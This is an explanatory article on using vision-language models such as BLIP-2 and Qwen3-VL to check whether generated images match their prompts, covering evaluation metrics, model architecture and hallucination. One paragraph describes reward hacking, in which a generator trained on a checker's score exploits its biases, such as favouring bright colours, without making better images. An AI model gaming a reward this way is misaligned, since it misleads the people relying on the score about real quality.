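# Captioning and vision-language models as checkers of generated images

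## What is checked in a generated image, and how a check is judged

An image generator, or text-to-image model, makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Generators often get part of the prompt wrong. For example, given "three red apples to the left of a blue cup", a generator might return a sharp, well-lit picture that matches the prompt except that it has only two apples. A person can spot the missing apple at a glance, but it is too expensive to pay people to look at every image that a public service produces, or at every image in a comparison of ten generators on thousands of prompts. Other models therefore now do most of this work. A checker is any model that people use to test a generated image.

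Many current checkers are vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and text as input and produce text. An early example is BLIP-2, a 2023 model that connected a ready-made image encoder to a ready-made language model. A VLM can test the apple picture in several ways. If the user asks only for a description, the output is a caption, perhaps "red apples beside a blue cup on a wooden table". That caption is true, but it leaves out the number of apples, so it can't be used to check the count. A caption that mentioned three apples would contain a hallucination, a statement that the image does not support. In visual question answering (VQA), the user asks a specific question, such as "How many apples are there?", and the answer "two" shows that the image is wrong. The user can also ask the VLM to score an image or choose the better of two, and a checker used this way is called a judge.

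Questions work best on small pieces of a prompt, called atoms. Each atom is one object, attribute, count or relation that a checker can test separately. The apple prompt has six atoms: there are apples, there is a cup, there are three apples, the apples are red, the cup is blue, and the apples are to the left of the cup. The two-apple picture matches five of the six.

Captioning began with photographs. By the mid-2010s neural networks could describe a photograph in one sentence, having learned from collections such as COCO, where people had written five captions for each picture. Neural text-to-image generators appeared at about the same time, and researchers soon ran captioners on their output. *Inferring Semantic Layout for Hierarchical Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2018) compared the captions of generated images with the prompts, because it should be possible to guess the prompt from a relevant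 and recognisable image. It also had people rank the images, in case the captioner was biased. Hinz, Heinrich and Wermter (2019) pointed out in *Semantic Object Accuracy for Generative Text-to-Image Synthesis* that most measures of the time judged only quality and ignored the prompt. They used an object detector to look for the things that the prompt named. CLIPScore, a single number for how closely an image and a text match, followed in 2021. *TIFA* (2023) moved to VQA, with questions written from the prompt. General-purpose VLMs now do much of the checking, including for generators that learn from their own output. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports the progress of one such generator using two independent VLMs that answer the same questions.

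### Four things to check

Faithfulness, which many papers call prompt alignment, is how closely an image matches its prompt. Visual quality is judged from the image alone and covers whether it looks real, whether it is attractive and whether anything in it is malformed. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) separates "alignment" with the text from "fidelity", meaning how much the image looks like a real photo. *A Survey on Quality Metrics for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) draws a similar line between "compositional quality" and "general image quality". Papers use these terms differently, though, and *EVALALIGN* (2024) treats "image faithfulness" as separate from alignment with the text.

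An image can easily have faithfulness or quality without the other. The two-apple picture may be flawless as a photograph, while another picture has all three apples but one of them melts into the cup. Scores trained on people's preferences mix the two. *GenEval* (2023) criticizes such scores for combining aesthetics, realism and alignment into one number, because a low number then doesn't show what went wrong.

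A generated image can also be checked against a content policy, the operator's rules for what the generator may show, for example on nudity, gore or real people. This standard can conflict with faithfulness to the prompt, because an image that faithfully depicts a forbidden scene breaks the policy. Policies also differ between operators, so whether an image is allowed depends on whose policy is applied.

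Some faults appear only over many images. Suppose the prompt is just "an apple" and 990 of 1,000 pictures show a red one. Every picture matches the prompt, but the generator has a strong habit of making apples red. *DefaultShift* (2026) audits the colours and backgrounds that generators fill in by default. Two older measures, the Inception Score and the Fréchet inception distance, also describe a whole set of images rather than single ones, as *Evaluating Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) notes. In an audit, the checker labels each image and the result is a tally of the labels. The tally barely changes if the checker mistakes red for green and green for red equally often, but if it errs in one direction only, the audit can show a habit that the generator doesn't have.

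### What the verdict is for

People use a checker's verdict to report a score for a generator, to reject an image, or to train the generator. How much error they can tolerate depends on the use. A false pass is a bad image that the checker accepts, and a false block is a good image that it rejects.

A reported score is an average over many images, so it can still rank generators correctly when the checker makes many errors. Suppose a checker passes 30% of bad images and blocks 10% of good ones. Generator X is right 80% of the time, so the checker accepts 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of its images. Generator Y is right 60% of the time and scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66%. The order is correct, though the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, and anyone who knows the two error rates can calculate the true figures. The order can be wrong if the error rates differ between generators. If Y's typical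 mistake is drawing two apples instead of three, and the checker is poor at counting, it might pass 70% of Y's bad images. Y would then score 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 82%, higher than X.

Errors don't average out when a checker is used to reject images, because every false pass reaches a user and every false block discards a good picture. For the apples, a false block wastes little more than the computing time for another attempt, so a strict checker makes sense. With a content policy, a false pass may show someone a harmful image, while a false block refuses a harmless request. An operator will usually accept more false blocks to prevent the worst false passes, but only up to a point, since a filter that blocked every image would prevent all false passes but make the generator useless.

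A checker's errors do the most harm when its score is used to train a generator. Training adjusts the generator, over a great many images, towards whatever raises the score. Random errors mostly slow this down, but systematic errors do not cancel out, and the generator drifts towards them. For example, *Guidance Matters* (2026) observes that scores built on human preferences tend to favour bright colours. This bias modestly distorts a reported score, but a generator in training could exploit it by making every apple more garish. Learning to raise the score without making better images is called reward hacking. Otani and colleagues mention a related weakness in CLIPScore, which uses the model CLIP to measure how well an image matches its text. The score can be inflated for a generator that was trained to optimise the match as CLIP measures it.

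### Why people are the yardstick, and why they disagree

Human labels serve as the reference for judging a check because no instrument measures whether a picture matches a sentence. People write the prompts and look at the results, so "to the left of a blue cup" means what competent readers take it to mean. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, call human annotation the gold standard but also slow and expensive, which is why automatic checkers are built. Studies commonly have three people label each image and take the majority's answer as the truth. Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026), in *NegT2IBench*, ask annotators one yes/no question for each object and each statement in a prompt, and count an image as correct only if every answer matches the prompt.

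People still disagree, often for reasons other than carelessness. Some wording is ambiguous. "To the left of" might mean the viewer's left or, if the prompt puts something beside a person, that person's left; *CROC* (2025) uses the viewer's. Other prompts need knowledge that a rater may lack. Wiles and colleagues give the example of a bottle of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which someone who has never seen one can't confirm. They also mention "a futuristic sculpture", on which two well-informed people may differ. Missing knowledge is the easier problem to fix. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026) show the rater reference pictures of the landmark, style or character next to the generated image.

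Raters' answers also depend on the form of the question. For *TIFA*, raters answered "Does the image match the text?" on a scale from 1 to 5 and were told to judge faithfulness, not quality. For *What You See is What You Read?* (2023), raters described the image to themselves, compared that description with the text and chose yes or no. Almost everyone would answer "no" for the two-apple picture, but on the five-point scale one rater might give it a 4 and another a 2, depending on how much the missing apple matters to them. Eldesokey and colleagues therefore use different tasks for different faults. Raters paint over the malformed parts of an image instead of grading the whole, and they mark written text word by word. Some disagreement also comes from haste. Otani and colleagues remark that crowd workers have a strong incentive to earn as much as they can in the shortest time, and some don't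 pay enough attention.

Disagreement among human annotators roughly indicates how well a checker can do, but it doesn't set a strict limit. Elfatairy and colleagues compare each annotator with the majority of the other two, and each checker with the majority of all three. The majority of three is a less noisy reference, so a checker can score higher than the annotators even if it is no more accurate than a careful person.

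### Measuring a checker against human labels

The table shows six invented images for the apple prompt. The human label is the majority verdict. The checker gives each image a score from 0 to 1 and accepts anything at 0.5 or above.

| Image | What it shows | Atoms right, of 6 | Human label | Checker's score | Checker's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three red apples left of a blue cup | 6 | correct | 0.90 | accept |
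| 2 | The same, with one apple partly hidden | 6 | correct | 0.85 | accept |
| 3 | Two red apples left of a blue cup | 5 | incorrect | 0.80 | accept |
| 4 | Three red apples right of a blue cup | 5 | incorrect | 0.60 | accept |
| 5 | Three red apples left of a blue cup, in dim light | 6 | correct | 0.40 | reject |
| 6 | One green apple left of a white cup | 3 | incorrect | 0.10 | reject |

Images 3 and 4 are false passes and image 5 is a false block. Precision is the share of accepted images that are correct. The checker accepts four images, of which two are correct, so precision is 2/4 = 0.50. Recall is the share of correct images that the checker accepts: two out of three, or 0.67. (Filters for unsafe images usually turn these words round. There the thing to find is the unsafe image, and recall is the share of unsafe images that the filter catches.)

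Precision and recall both depend on the threshold. At 0.82 the checker accepts only images 1 and 2, and precision rises to 1 while recall stays at 0.67. At 0.30 it accepts everything except image 6, which brings recall to 1 and precision to 3/5 = 0.60. Any threshold low enough to accept the dim picture also accepts the two-apple picture, because the checker wrongly scores the two-apple picture higher.

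AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures that ordering without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of correct images accepted against the share of incorrect images accepted as the threshold moves. The area equals the chance that the checker scores a randomly chosen correct image above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half a win. A guessing checker gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. In the table, three correct and three incorrect images make nine pairs. Images 1 and 2 each outscore all three incorrect images, which gives six wins. Image 5 outscores only image 6, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78.

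A respectable AUROC can go with poor verdicts. At the threshold of 0.5 this checker agrees with the human label on three images out of six. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

People call half of the images correct, and the checker accepts two thirds of all the images. By chance they would agree on 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/2 of the images. Their actual agreement is also 1/2, so kappa is 0. Moving the threshold to 0.82, with the same scores, raises agreement to 5/6 and kappa to 0.67, while chance agreement stays at 1/2. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same correction to several raters and to graded scales, and researchers often use it to report how far human raters agree.

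Precision also depends on how many of the generator's images are good. The checker described earlier passes 30% of bad images and blocks 10% of good ones. If the generator is right 80% of the time, the checker accepts 72 good images and 6 bad ones in every hundred generated, a precision of 92%. If the generator is right only 20% of the time, the checker accepts 18 good images and 24 bad ones, and precision falls to 43% even though its error rates are the same. A precision figure measured on one generator is therefore a poor guide to the checker's precision on another.

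When the human label is a grade instead of a yes or no, the usual measure is correlation, which runs from −1 (opposite order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order). Kendall's version compares images two at a time. The six images make 15 pairs, and the atom counts tie on four of them. The checker's scores agree with the atom counts on nine of the other 11 pairs and reverse the order on two (image 5 against images 3 and 4). That gives (9 − 2)/15 = 0.47, or 7/√(15 × 11) = 0.54 in the common variant that allows for ties. Spearman's correlation compares the images' ranks in the two lists, and Pearson's uses the raw numbers.

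A correlation can also be computed across generators instead of images. *TextCanvasBench* (2026), for instance, averages the human scores for each of nine generators and compares the resulting ranking with an automatic one. Averaging hides errors on single images, as it did for generators X and Y above. Wiles and colleagues therefore treat ranking generators, choosing between two images and scoring one image as separate tasks, and warn that the best automatic measure for one task may not be the best for another. Someone who wants to reject single images needs the checker's error rates on single images, however well it ranks generators.

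## How BLIP-2 turns an image into words, and what later models changed

A checker's errors on single images depend partly on how much of each image reaches the part of the model that produces the verdict. BLIP-2 is useful for tracing that route because its parts are separate and later designs are easy to describe as changes to them. To avoid the cost of training a large vision-language model from scratch, Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *BLIP-2*, used a ready-made image encoder and language model. They kept both frozen, leaving their parameters (the numbers inside a neural network) unchanged, and trained only a connector between them. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, describes current vision-language models as having the same three parts: a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them.

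### One image, step by step

Suppose the picture of two apples beside a blue cup is 1,024 pixels wide and high. BLIP-2 first shrinks it to 224 × 224 pixels. The image encoder then cuts it into a 16 × 16 grid of 256 patches, each 14 pixels wide and high. Each patch covers 64 × 64 pixels of the original. The encoder turns every patch into a vector, a list of numbers, and repeatedly updates each vector using the others. The vector for a patch of red skin can come to reflect the whole apple and the cup next to it. One extra vector represents the image as a whole. In the smaller of the two encoders Li and colleagues tried, each of the 257 vectors holds 1,024 numbers.

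That encoder came from CLIP, which OpenAI released in January 2021. CLIP is a pair of models, one for images and one for text, and each of them reduces its input to a single vector. OpenAI trained the pair on 400 million images and captions from the web. At each training step the two models process a batch of images with their captions. The similarity s(i, j) of image i and caption j is the dot product of their vectors: multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up the results. For image i the training minimises

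loss(i) = −log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over all captions in the batch and τ is a scaling number that the model also learns. The loss is small when the image's own caption scores far above the others. A mirror-image formula does the same for each caption over all the images. This is contrastive training, and it rewards whatever tells an image apart from the rest of its batch. If only one picture in the batch shows apples, the word "apples" is enough to identify it, so there is little pressure to represent how many there are.

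BLIP-2's connector, the Querying Transformer or Q-Former, condenses the 257 vectors into 32. It starts from 32 vectors of 768 numbers each, called queries. The queries are the same for every image, and their values come from training. They collect information from the image by cross-attention. For each patch, the Q-Former computes a key, which works like a label, and a value, which holds the content. It compares a query q with every key and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

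w(i) = exp(q·k(i)/√d) / Σ_j exp(q·k(j)/√d)

Here k(i) is the key of patch i and d is the length of a key. The output is the weighted average of the values, Σ w(i) v(i). If a query has a weight of 0.45 on each of two apple patches and the remaining 0.10 is spread over the other patches, its output is mostly information about apples. The Q-Former performs this calculation in every second layer. In every layer, the queries also exchange information through self-attention, which is the same calculation with keys and values computed from the queries instead of the patches.

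A single linear layer then converts each of the 32 vectors to the length that the language model uses for its word vectors. BLIP-2 puts them in front of the text prompt, so the language model processes the picture as if it were 32 extra words. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), adds one token to the text, and repeats. For question answering, Li and colleagues used beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial answers at each step instead of only the best one. Each new token depends on both the image and the words already written, and a frozen language model retains strong word patterns learned from text, which is one source of hallucination.

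### What the bottleneck can lose

The shrunken apple picture has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 colour values, and the encoder turns these into 257 × 1,024 = 263,168 numbers. The Q-Former passes on 32 × 768 = 24,576 numbers, about an eleventh as many. Li and colleagues intended this reduction, and describe the Q-Former as an information bottleneck that gives the language model the most useful visual information and removes the rest. They say this makes it easier to connect a language model that has never processed an image. However, the removed information may include the fault that a checker needs to find.

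Shrinking the image to 224 pixels removes some detail before the encoder starts. Letters 20 pixels high in the original picture become less than 4.5 pixels high, and no later part of the model can restore the lost detail. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, doubled the image width from 224 to 448 pixels in the last stage of training their models, because reading text and charts needs fine detail. A larger input has limited benefit for BLIP-2, because the Q-Former always returns 32 vectors. When Li and colleagues trained BLIP-2 further on question answering, they used images 490 pixels wide. These have 35 × 35 = 1,225 patches, which the Q-Former still had to reduce to 32 vectors.

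BLIP-2 may lose exact counts for a different reason, which is that cross-attention gives each query a weighted average of the patches' value vectors. If all of a query's weight falls on apple patches with the same value vector v, the average is v whether there are two apples or three. BLIP-2 can still count to some extent, because real patch vectors differ, the encoder may already have encoded the number, and different queries can pick out different apples. The risk to exact counts is only an inference from the design, and a measured error rate would be better evidence.

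Another reason for caution is that Li and colleagues randomly cropped the training images and flipped some of them horizontally, a common way to add variety to a dataset. A flipped picture keeps its old caption, so "apples to the left of a cup" may accompany apples on the right. A crop can remove one of three apples while the caption still mentions three. This probably weakens the model on atoms that generators often get wrong, although other training data could make up for some of it.

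### How the Q-Former learned what to keep

Li and colleagues trained the Q-Former in two stages on 129 million captioned images. The first stage does not use the language model. The Q-Former has its own text side, which shares self-attention layers with the queries, and it learns three tasks at once. Each task uses a different attention mask, a table of which positions may take information from which others. Only the queries have cross-attention to the image, so the text side can receive image information only through them.

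| Task | Queries may draw on | Text may draw on | Training goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | the image and each other | the text alone | a higher similarity for true pairs than for false ones |
| Image-grounded text generation | the image and each other | all queries and the earlier words | the right next word of the caption |
| Matching | the image, each other and the text | all queries and the whole text | a correct "matched" or "unmatched" |

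The contrastive task works as in CLIP, except that there are 32 image vectors instead of one. The Q-Former compares each with the text vector and takes the highest similarity. The mask stops the queries and the caption from attending to each other, because otherwise the queries could copy the caption.

In image-grounded text generation, the text side generates the caption word by word. It has access to the image only through the queries, so they must carry everything the caption mentions. This trains the queries to extract useful content, but only the kind that captions include. If people write "apples on a table" under pictures of two, three or five apples, the task does not train the queries to carry the number.

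In the matching task, the queries and the text can attend to each other. A small classifier scores each of the 32 query outputs for "matched", and the average is the pair's score. Random mismatches would be too easy, so Li and colleagues picked hard negatives, which are mismatched pairs that the contrastive task rates as similar. A typical one would be a picture of green apples with a caption about red ones. The tasks also support each other. When Li and colleagues trained the model further on COCO's captioned photographs, adding text generation to the other two tasks raised the share of images where the model ranked a correct caption first from 84.5% to 85.4%.

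The second stage attaches the language model. The language model and the image encoder stay frozen, while the Q-Former and the linear layer are trained to produce vectors from which the language model will write the right caption. Li and colleagues tried two families of language model. OPT, which had been trained only on ordinary text, wrote the whole caption from the image. FlanT5, which had also been trained to follow written instructions, was given the image and the first half of the caption and wrote the second half. Without the first stage, both did much worse at answering questions about images, and OPT got worse as training went on. Training the largest version took less than nine days in total on one machine with 16 graphics processors.

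### A caption, an answer or a match score

Once trained, BLIP-2 can check the apple picture in three ways. To get a caption, the user gives the language model the image vectors and the opening words "a photo of", and the model continues the sentence. To get an answer to a question, the user replaces those words with "Question: How many apples are there? Answer:" for OPT, or with a template ending in "Short answer:" for FlanT5. Li and colleagues also set the beam search to favour short answers, which better match the one or two words people usually give. To get a match score, the user doesn't need the language model. The Q-Former takes the picture and the whole prompt, "three red apples to the left of a blue cup", and returns the score from the matching task.

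The match score has the advantage that the prompt enters the Q-Former, so words like "three" and "left" can influence what the queries collect from the image. In ordinary question answering with BLIP-2, the question goes only to the language model. The language model therefore receives the same 32 vectors for "How many apples are there?" as for "What colour is the cup?", and if those vectors don't encode the number of apples, rewording the question won't recover it. When Li and colleagues trained BLIP-2 specifically for question answering, they gave the question to the Q-Former as well. InstructBLIP, a successor from 2023, did the same with instructions of all kinds.

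However, a match score is one number for the whole prompt, so it doesn't show which atom is wrong, and a high score may only mean that most of them are right. It's also slow for searching large collections, since the model has to run separately on every pair of image and text. For search, Li and colleagues picked the best 128 candidates by contrastive similarity and then ranked them by match score.

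### Captioning and filtering from the start

BLIP-2's predecessor, *BLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022), already contained a checker. At the time, such models were usually trained on web images and their accompanying text, much of which is useless as a description. For example, one picture in the paper came with the words "from bridge near my house", while BLIP captioned it "a flock of birds flying over a lake at sunset".

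Li and colleagues used a method called CapFilt, short for captioning and filtering, to remove web text that didn't match its image. They trained one copy of BLIP on COCO as a captioner and another as a filter. The captioner wrote one new caption for each web image. The filter then applied the matching task to both the web text and the new caption, and discarded any text it classified as unmatched. They trained a new model on the remaining pairs, together with captions written by people. With 14 million images, this model ranked a correct caption first for 80.6% of COCO test images, compared with 78.4% for a model trained on the raw web text. The gains were modest, but using both parts worked better than using only the captioner (79.1%) or only the filter (79.7%).

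In one experiment with CapFilt, Li and colleagues gave the captioner and the filter the same parameters. The filter then rejected only 8% of the captions, compared with 25% when the parameters were separate, and the final model was worse. Sharing parameters probably made the filter miss the same kinds of mistakes that the captioner made. The same could happen whenever a checker and an image generator share a component. Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, processes its prompts with CLIP's text encoder, so a CLIP-based check of its pictures is not fully independent.

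The other experiment compared two ways of writing captions. Beam search looks for the most probable sentence, while nucleus sampling draws each word at random from the likely ones. The filter rejected 25% of the sampled captions and 19% of the beam search captions, but the model trained on the sampled captions performed better. Li and colleagues suggest that beam search produces safe captions that are common in the dataset, so the model learns little from them. This tendency is also a problem for a checker, because a fault in a generated image is often an unusual detail that a safe caption is likely to omit.

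BLIP-2 used a variant of this procedure. A large BLIP captioner wrote ten captions for each web image, CLIP ranked these and the original web text by their similarity to the image, and Li and colleagues kept the top two. Ranking is more lenient than BLIP's filter, which could reject every text, because two of the eleven texts enter the training data even if all are poor. BLIP-2 can also learn mistakes that CLIP fails to detect, such as a wrong count.

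### How good BLIP-2 was

BLIP-2's results were excellent for early 2023. Its Q-Former has 188 million parameters, 54 times fewer than DeepMind had to train for Flamingo80B a year earlier. BLIP-2 still scored 65.0 on VQAv2, a standard test of questions about photographs, compared with 56.3 for Flamingo80B. Both scores are zero-shot, meaning that neither model had trained on the test's own questions. On NoCaps, which asks for captions of photographs with many objects that COCO's captions don't cover, BLIP-2 reached a CIDEr score of 121.6, up from 113.2 for BLIP. CIDEr measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions that people wrote, and gives more weight to distinctive phrases. The NoCaps result required training more parameters, 1.1 billion in total, because Li and colleagues first trained the model further on COCO and adjusted the image encoder too.

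At a score of 65, the model also lost about a third of the possible credit on fairly ordinary questions. How much it lost depended heavily on the language model. With the same image encoder, BLIP-2 scored 52.6 with the larger OPT and 63.0 with a smaller FlanT5. The bigger image encoder added less than a point to the FlanT5 version. A VLM may therefore answer wrongly even when it has registered what is in the image, and two checkers with identical encoders can have quite different error rates. On OK-VQA, whose questions need outside knowledge, Flamingo80B still beat BLIP-2 by 50.6 to 45.9, which Li and colleagues attributed to Flamingo's much larger language model.

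The BLIP-2 paper also reports that showing the model a few solved examples first did not improve its answers, probably because it had trained on only one image and one text at a time. BLIP-2 could also give wrong answers because its language model's knowledge was wrong or out of date.

### From 32 vectors to thousands

Later models dropped the Q-Former first. LLaVA, also from 2023, connected a CLIP encoder to a language model much more directly. *Counting Circuits* (2026), which compares how several VLMs count, describes LLaVA's successor, LLaVA-1.5, as a direct bridge with no Q-Former. A simple projector converts each patch vector separately and passes all of them to the language model. LLaVA's developers also used instruction tuning, which is training on examples of requests and good responses, here about images. BLIP-2's ability to follow instructions came entirely from the existing language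 model it used.

The Q-Former selects information from the image before the question is known. A model like LLaVA instead passes every patch vector to the language model, which processes them together with the question and can draw on whichever are relevant at each word of its answer. It can therefore use different parts of the image for a question about the cup and a question about the apples. The longer input takes more computing time for every image.

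By late 2025, Alibaba's open model Qwen3-VL accepted images at their own resolution, so a larger picture produced more vectors, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Its encoder is a version of SigLIP 2, a relative of CLIP trained to judge separately whether each pair of image and text matches. A two-layer projector then merges each square of four neighbouring vectors into one. *GroundAnything* (2026), a model for locating objects that uses the encoder of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, divides an image into as many as 4,096 patches and merges them into 1,024 vectors, 32 times as many as BLIP-2 passes on. For a square picture, its grid of patches is four times finer in each direction than BLIP-2's.

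Training also changed. The Qwen team froze the encoder and language model only during a warm-up, which trained the projector on 67 billion tokens. They then trained all the parts together on about two trillion more. Part of the data came from a successor to CapFilt, in which a version of the older Qwen2.5-VL rewrote the captions of web images, using the original text as a guide, to add attributes, spatial layout and context. Richer captions should reduce BLIP-2's problem with details that captions left out. But any model trained on the rewritten captions can learn the rewriting model's mistakes, so two recent VLMs may be less independent than their different names suggest. Brown and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, also used captions from Qwen2.5-VL in their experiments.

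Qwen3-VL also feeds the image into the language model at several depths. Vectors from three intermediate layers of the encoder go into the first three layers of the language model, in addition to the ordinary ones at the start. This technique, DeepStack, is meant to preserve both fine detail and general content. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, tested which route determines the answer. They recoloured one object in a photograph, such as a red bus made blue, and sent the altered photograph through one route and the original through the other. In the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, between 65% and 74% of the answers changed when the start of the language model received the altered photograph, and none changed when only the later layers did. In the original DeepStack model, 5% changed when the start received it and 63%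 when only the later layers did.

The later layers still have some use in Qwen3-VL. Du and colleagues blurred a pattern of stripes until the larger and smaller versions of the model each lost 50 percentage points of accuracy. When they restored the sharp image in the later layers only, the larger version regained 48 points and the smaller one 8. Two checkers from the same family, with the same design, can therefore react very differently to a blurred detail. Du and colleagues also found that the Q-Former has not completely disappeared. IBM's Granite Vision 4.1 uses four small ones among its seven extra routes for image information.

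### Joint training and reasoning

With Qwen3.5, in 2026, Alibaba stopped adding vision to a finished language model. Qwen3.5 was trained on mixed sequences of text, images and video from the start, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), a search model built on it. Qwen3.5 keeps a separate image encoder but drops the extra DeepStack routes, according to *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing* (2026), which compares the two generations.

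To test how much these choices matter, Brown and colleagues trained a series of models with up to 6.4 billion language-model parameters, all on the same data and with the same total amount of computation. An encoder trained together with the language model did as well as one trained separately beforehand. Leaving out the encoder and feeding raw patches to the language model made answers about images worse, especially for text and charts, even when the language model got the encoder's share of parameters. Starting with text alone and adding images later also lowered the visual scores. Freezing parts of BLIP-2 thus saved a great deal of money in 2023 but probably made it less accurate. The study also gives anyone choosing a checker that must read lettering a reason to test models without an encoder especially carefully.

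The other large change is reasoning. The Qwen team released Qwen3-VL in two versions, one of which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and Qwen3.5 does this by default. The newest open model in the family accepts text, images and video and lets the user turn reasoning off or choose one of four effort levels, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). A checker that reasons can list the apples one by one, with their positions, before it gives a number, but it can't recover lettering that the encoder never captured.

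Together, these changes have had a large but uneven effect. Qwen publishes scores for its 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 alongside those of an older Qwen3-VL model with 30 billion parameters. The smaller, newer model scores 96.3 against 90.0 on CountBench, a test of counting objects, and 92.6 against 72.5 on VlmsAreBlind, a set of very simple tasks with lines and shapes. It is slightly behind, at 65.0 against 66.0, on HallusionBench, which tests for answers that the image contradicts, and it scores below 20 on BabyVision, a set of elementary visual puzzles. None of these tests uses generated images with their prompts, so a score of 96 on counting doesn't mean that a checker will catch 96% of counting errors in generated images.

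Companies that sell access to closed models seldom publish how their encoders and connectors are built, so anyone who uses such a model as a checker has to test how small a detail it can detect, for example by asking it about smaller and smaller lettering.

### Reasons to keep using BLIP-2

There is little reason to choose BLIP-2 for general question answering in new work. The version with the smaller FlanT5 has 4.1 billion parameters in total, about as many as the small Qwen3.5, so it doesn't save memory.

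A better reason to keep using BLIP and BLIP-2 is to compare new generators with published results. *TIFA* tried BLIP-2 as one of the models that answered its questions about generated images, and T2I-CompBench, another benchmark from 2023, uses the older BLIP to check colours, shapes and textures. Scores depend on which model gave the answers, so researchers making such a comparison have to run the old checker again, despite its faults. BLIP is also part of other tools, such as ImageReward, which scores generated images according to human preferences.

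The match score also still has some use. It requires only the encoder and the Q-Former, which together have 474 million parameters in the smaller version, and is computed in a single pass without generating text. This takes little enough computation for a first sorting of very large numbers of images, provided that a more capable model or a person examines the ones that matter.

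## What describing models get wrong

The word patterns that a VLM's language model learned from text can override what the image shows. This tendency, which researchers call the language prior, causes many of the errors that matter when checking generated images, though some start in the image encoder.

### Objects invented and objects left out

An early test for hallucination in captions is CHAIR, which compares the objects that a caption mentions with the objects that people labelled in COCO's photographs. *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) gives its two measures:

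CHAIR_i = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR_s = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

Suppose the labels for a photograph are apples, cup, spoon, table and window. The caption "apples, a cup and a spoon on a table, next to a plate" mentions five objects, one of which, the plate, is not in the labels, so its CHAIR_i is 0.2. The caption "apples and a cup" gets a perfect 0, although it leaves out three of the five labelled objects. *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance* therefore recommends also reporting F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). The longer caption has an F1 of 0.80 and the shorter one 0.57.

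Asking about a specific object prevents the model from leaving it out. POPE, from 2023, contains 27,000 yes/no questions, such as "Is there a spoon in the image?", about photographs from three collections. Half name an absent object, chosen in one of three ways: at random, from the objects most common in the collection, or from those that usually appear with something in the picture, such as a fork when there is a knife. If a model wrongly answers "yes" more often for the fork than for a random object, part of the cause is that forks and knives usually appear together. *Mask What Matters* (2026) uses a corrected version of POPE's COCO questions because some of the original labels were wrong or ambiguous.

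Researchers still run CHAIR and POPE mainly on older models. *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (2026) applies its correction method to LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP and reports F1 scores of 87.7% and 85.6% on POPE. A model that always answered "yes" would score 67%. Even with the correction, 10.0% of the objects mentioned in LLaVA-1.5's captions and 14.2% of those in InstructBLIP's were not in the images.

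Newer models do very well on ordinary pictures. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) asked GPT-5 whether things were present in a set of images, and it answered 97.1% of the questions correctly. On versions altered to contradict expectations, it answered 57.7% correctly and gave the expected but wrong answer 36.5% of the time.

### How a common caption beats a true one

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a correction for the language prior. A VLM that writes captions can also rate a caption that someone else wrote. It calculates the probability of each word, given the image and the words before it, and the product is P(text given image). (In practice Lin and colleagues use an average over the words, so that long captions aren't at a disadvantage.) A common caption gets a high score partly because it is common.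 To reduce this advantage, they divide by a power of the caption's general probability:

score = P(text given image) / P(text)^α

The formula comes from Bayes' rule, in which P(text given image) is proportional to P(image given text) × P(text). P(text) reflects how often the caption appeared in training. If every candidate caption is equally likely in the test, P(text) only distorts the comparison, and α should be 1 to cancel it. If captions are as frequent in the test as they were in training, P(text) is useful and α should be 0. Lin and colleagues estimate P(text) by giving the model a few images of random noise and averaging the probabilities it assigns to the caption.

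Suppose a generator has produced an ordinary apple coloured blue, and a VLM rates three captions. The probabilities are invented.

| Caption | P(text given image) | P(text) | Score, α = 0 | Score, α = 0.5 | Score, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a red apple on a plate" (false) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 |
| "a blue apple on a plate" (true) | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| "a glass apple on a plate" (false) | 0.0002 | 0.000001 | 0.0002 | 0.2 | 200 |

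Without the correction, the red apple caption scores twice as high as the blue apple caption, which is the true one. But the image has only doubled the probability of the red apple caption, while it has made the blue apple caption 100 times as probable. The blue apple caption scores higher than the red once α is above about 0.15. At α = 1, however, the very rare glass apple caption gets the highest score. Full correction tends to overrate rare captions, so an intermediate value often works best.

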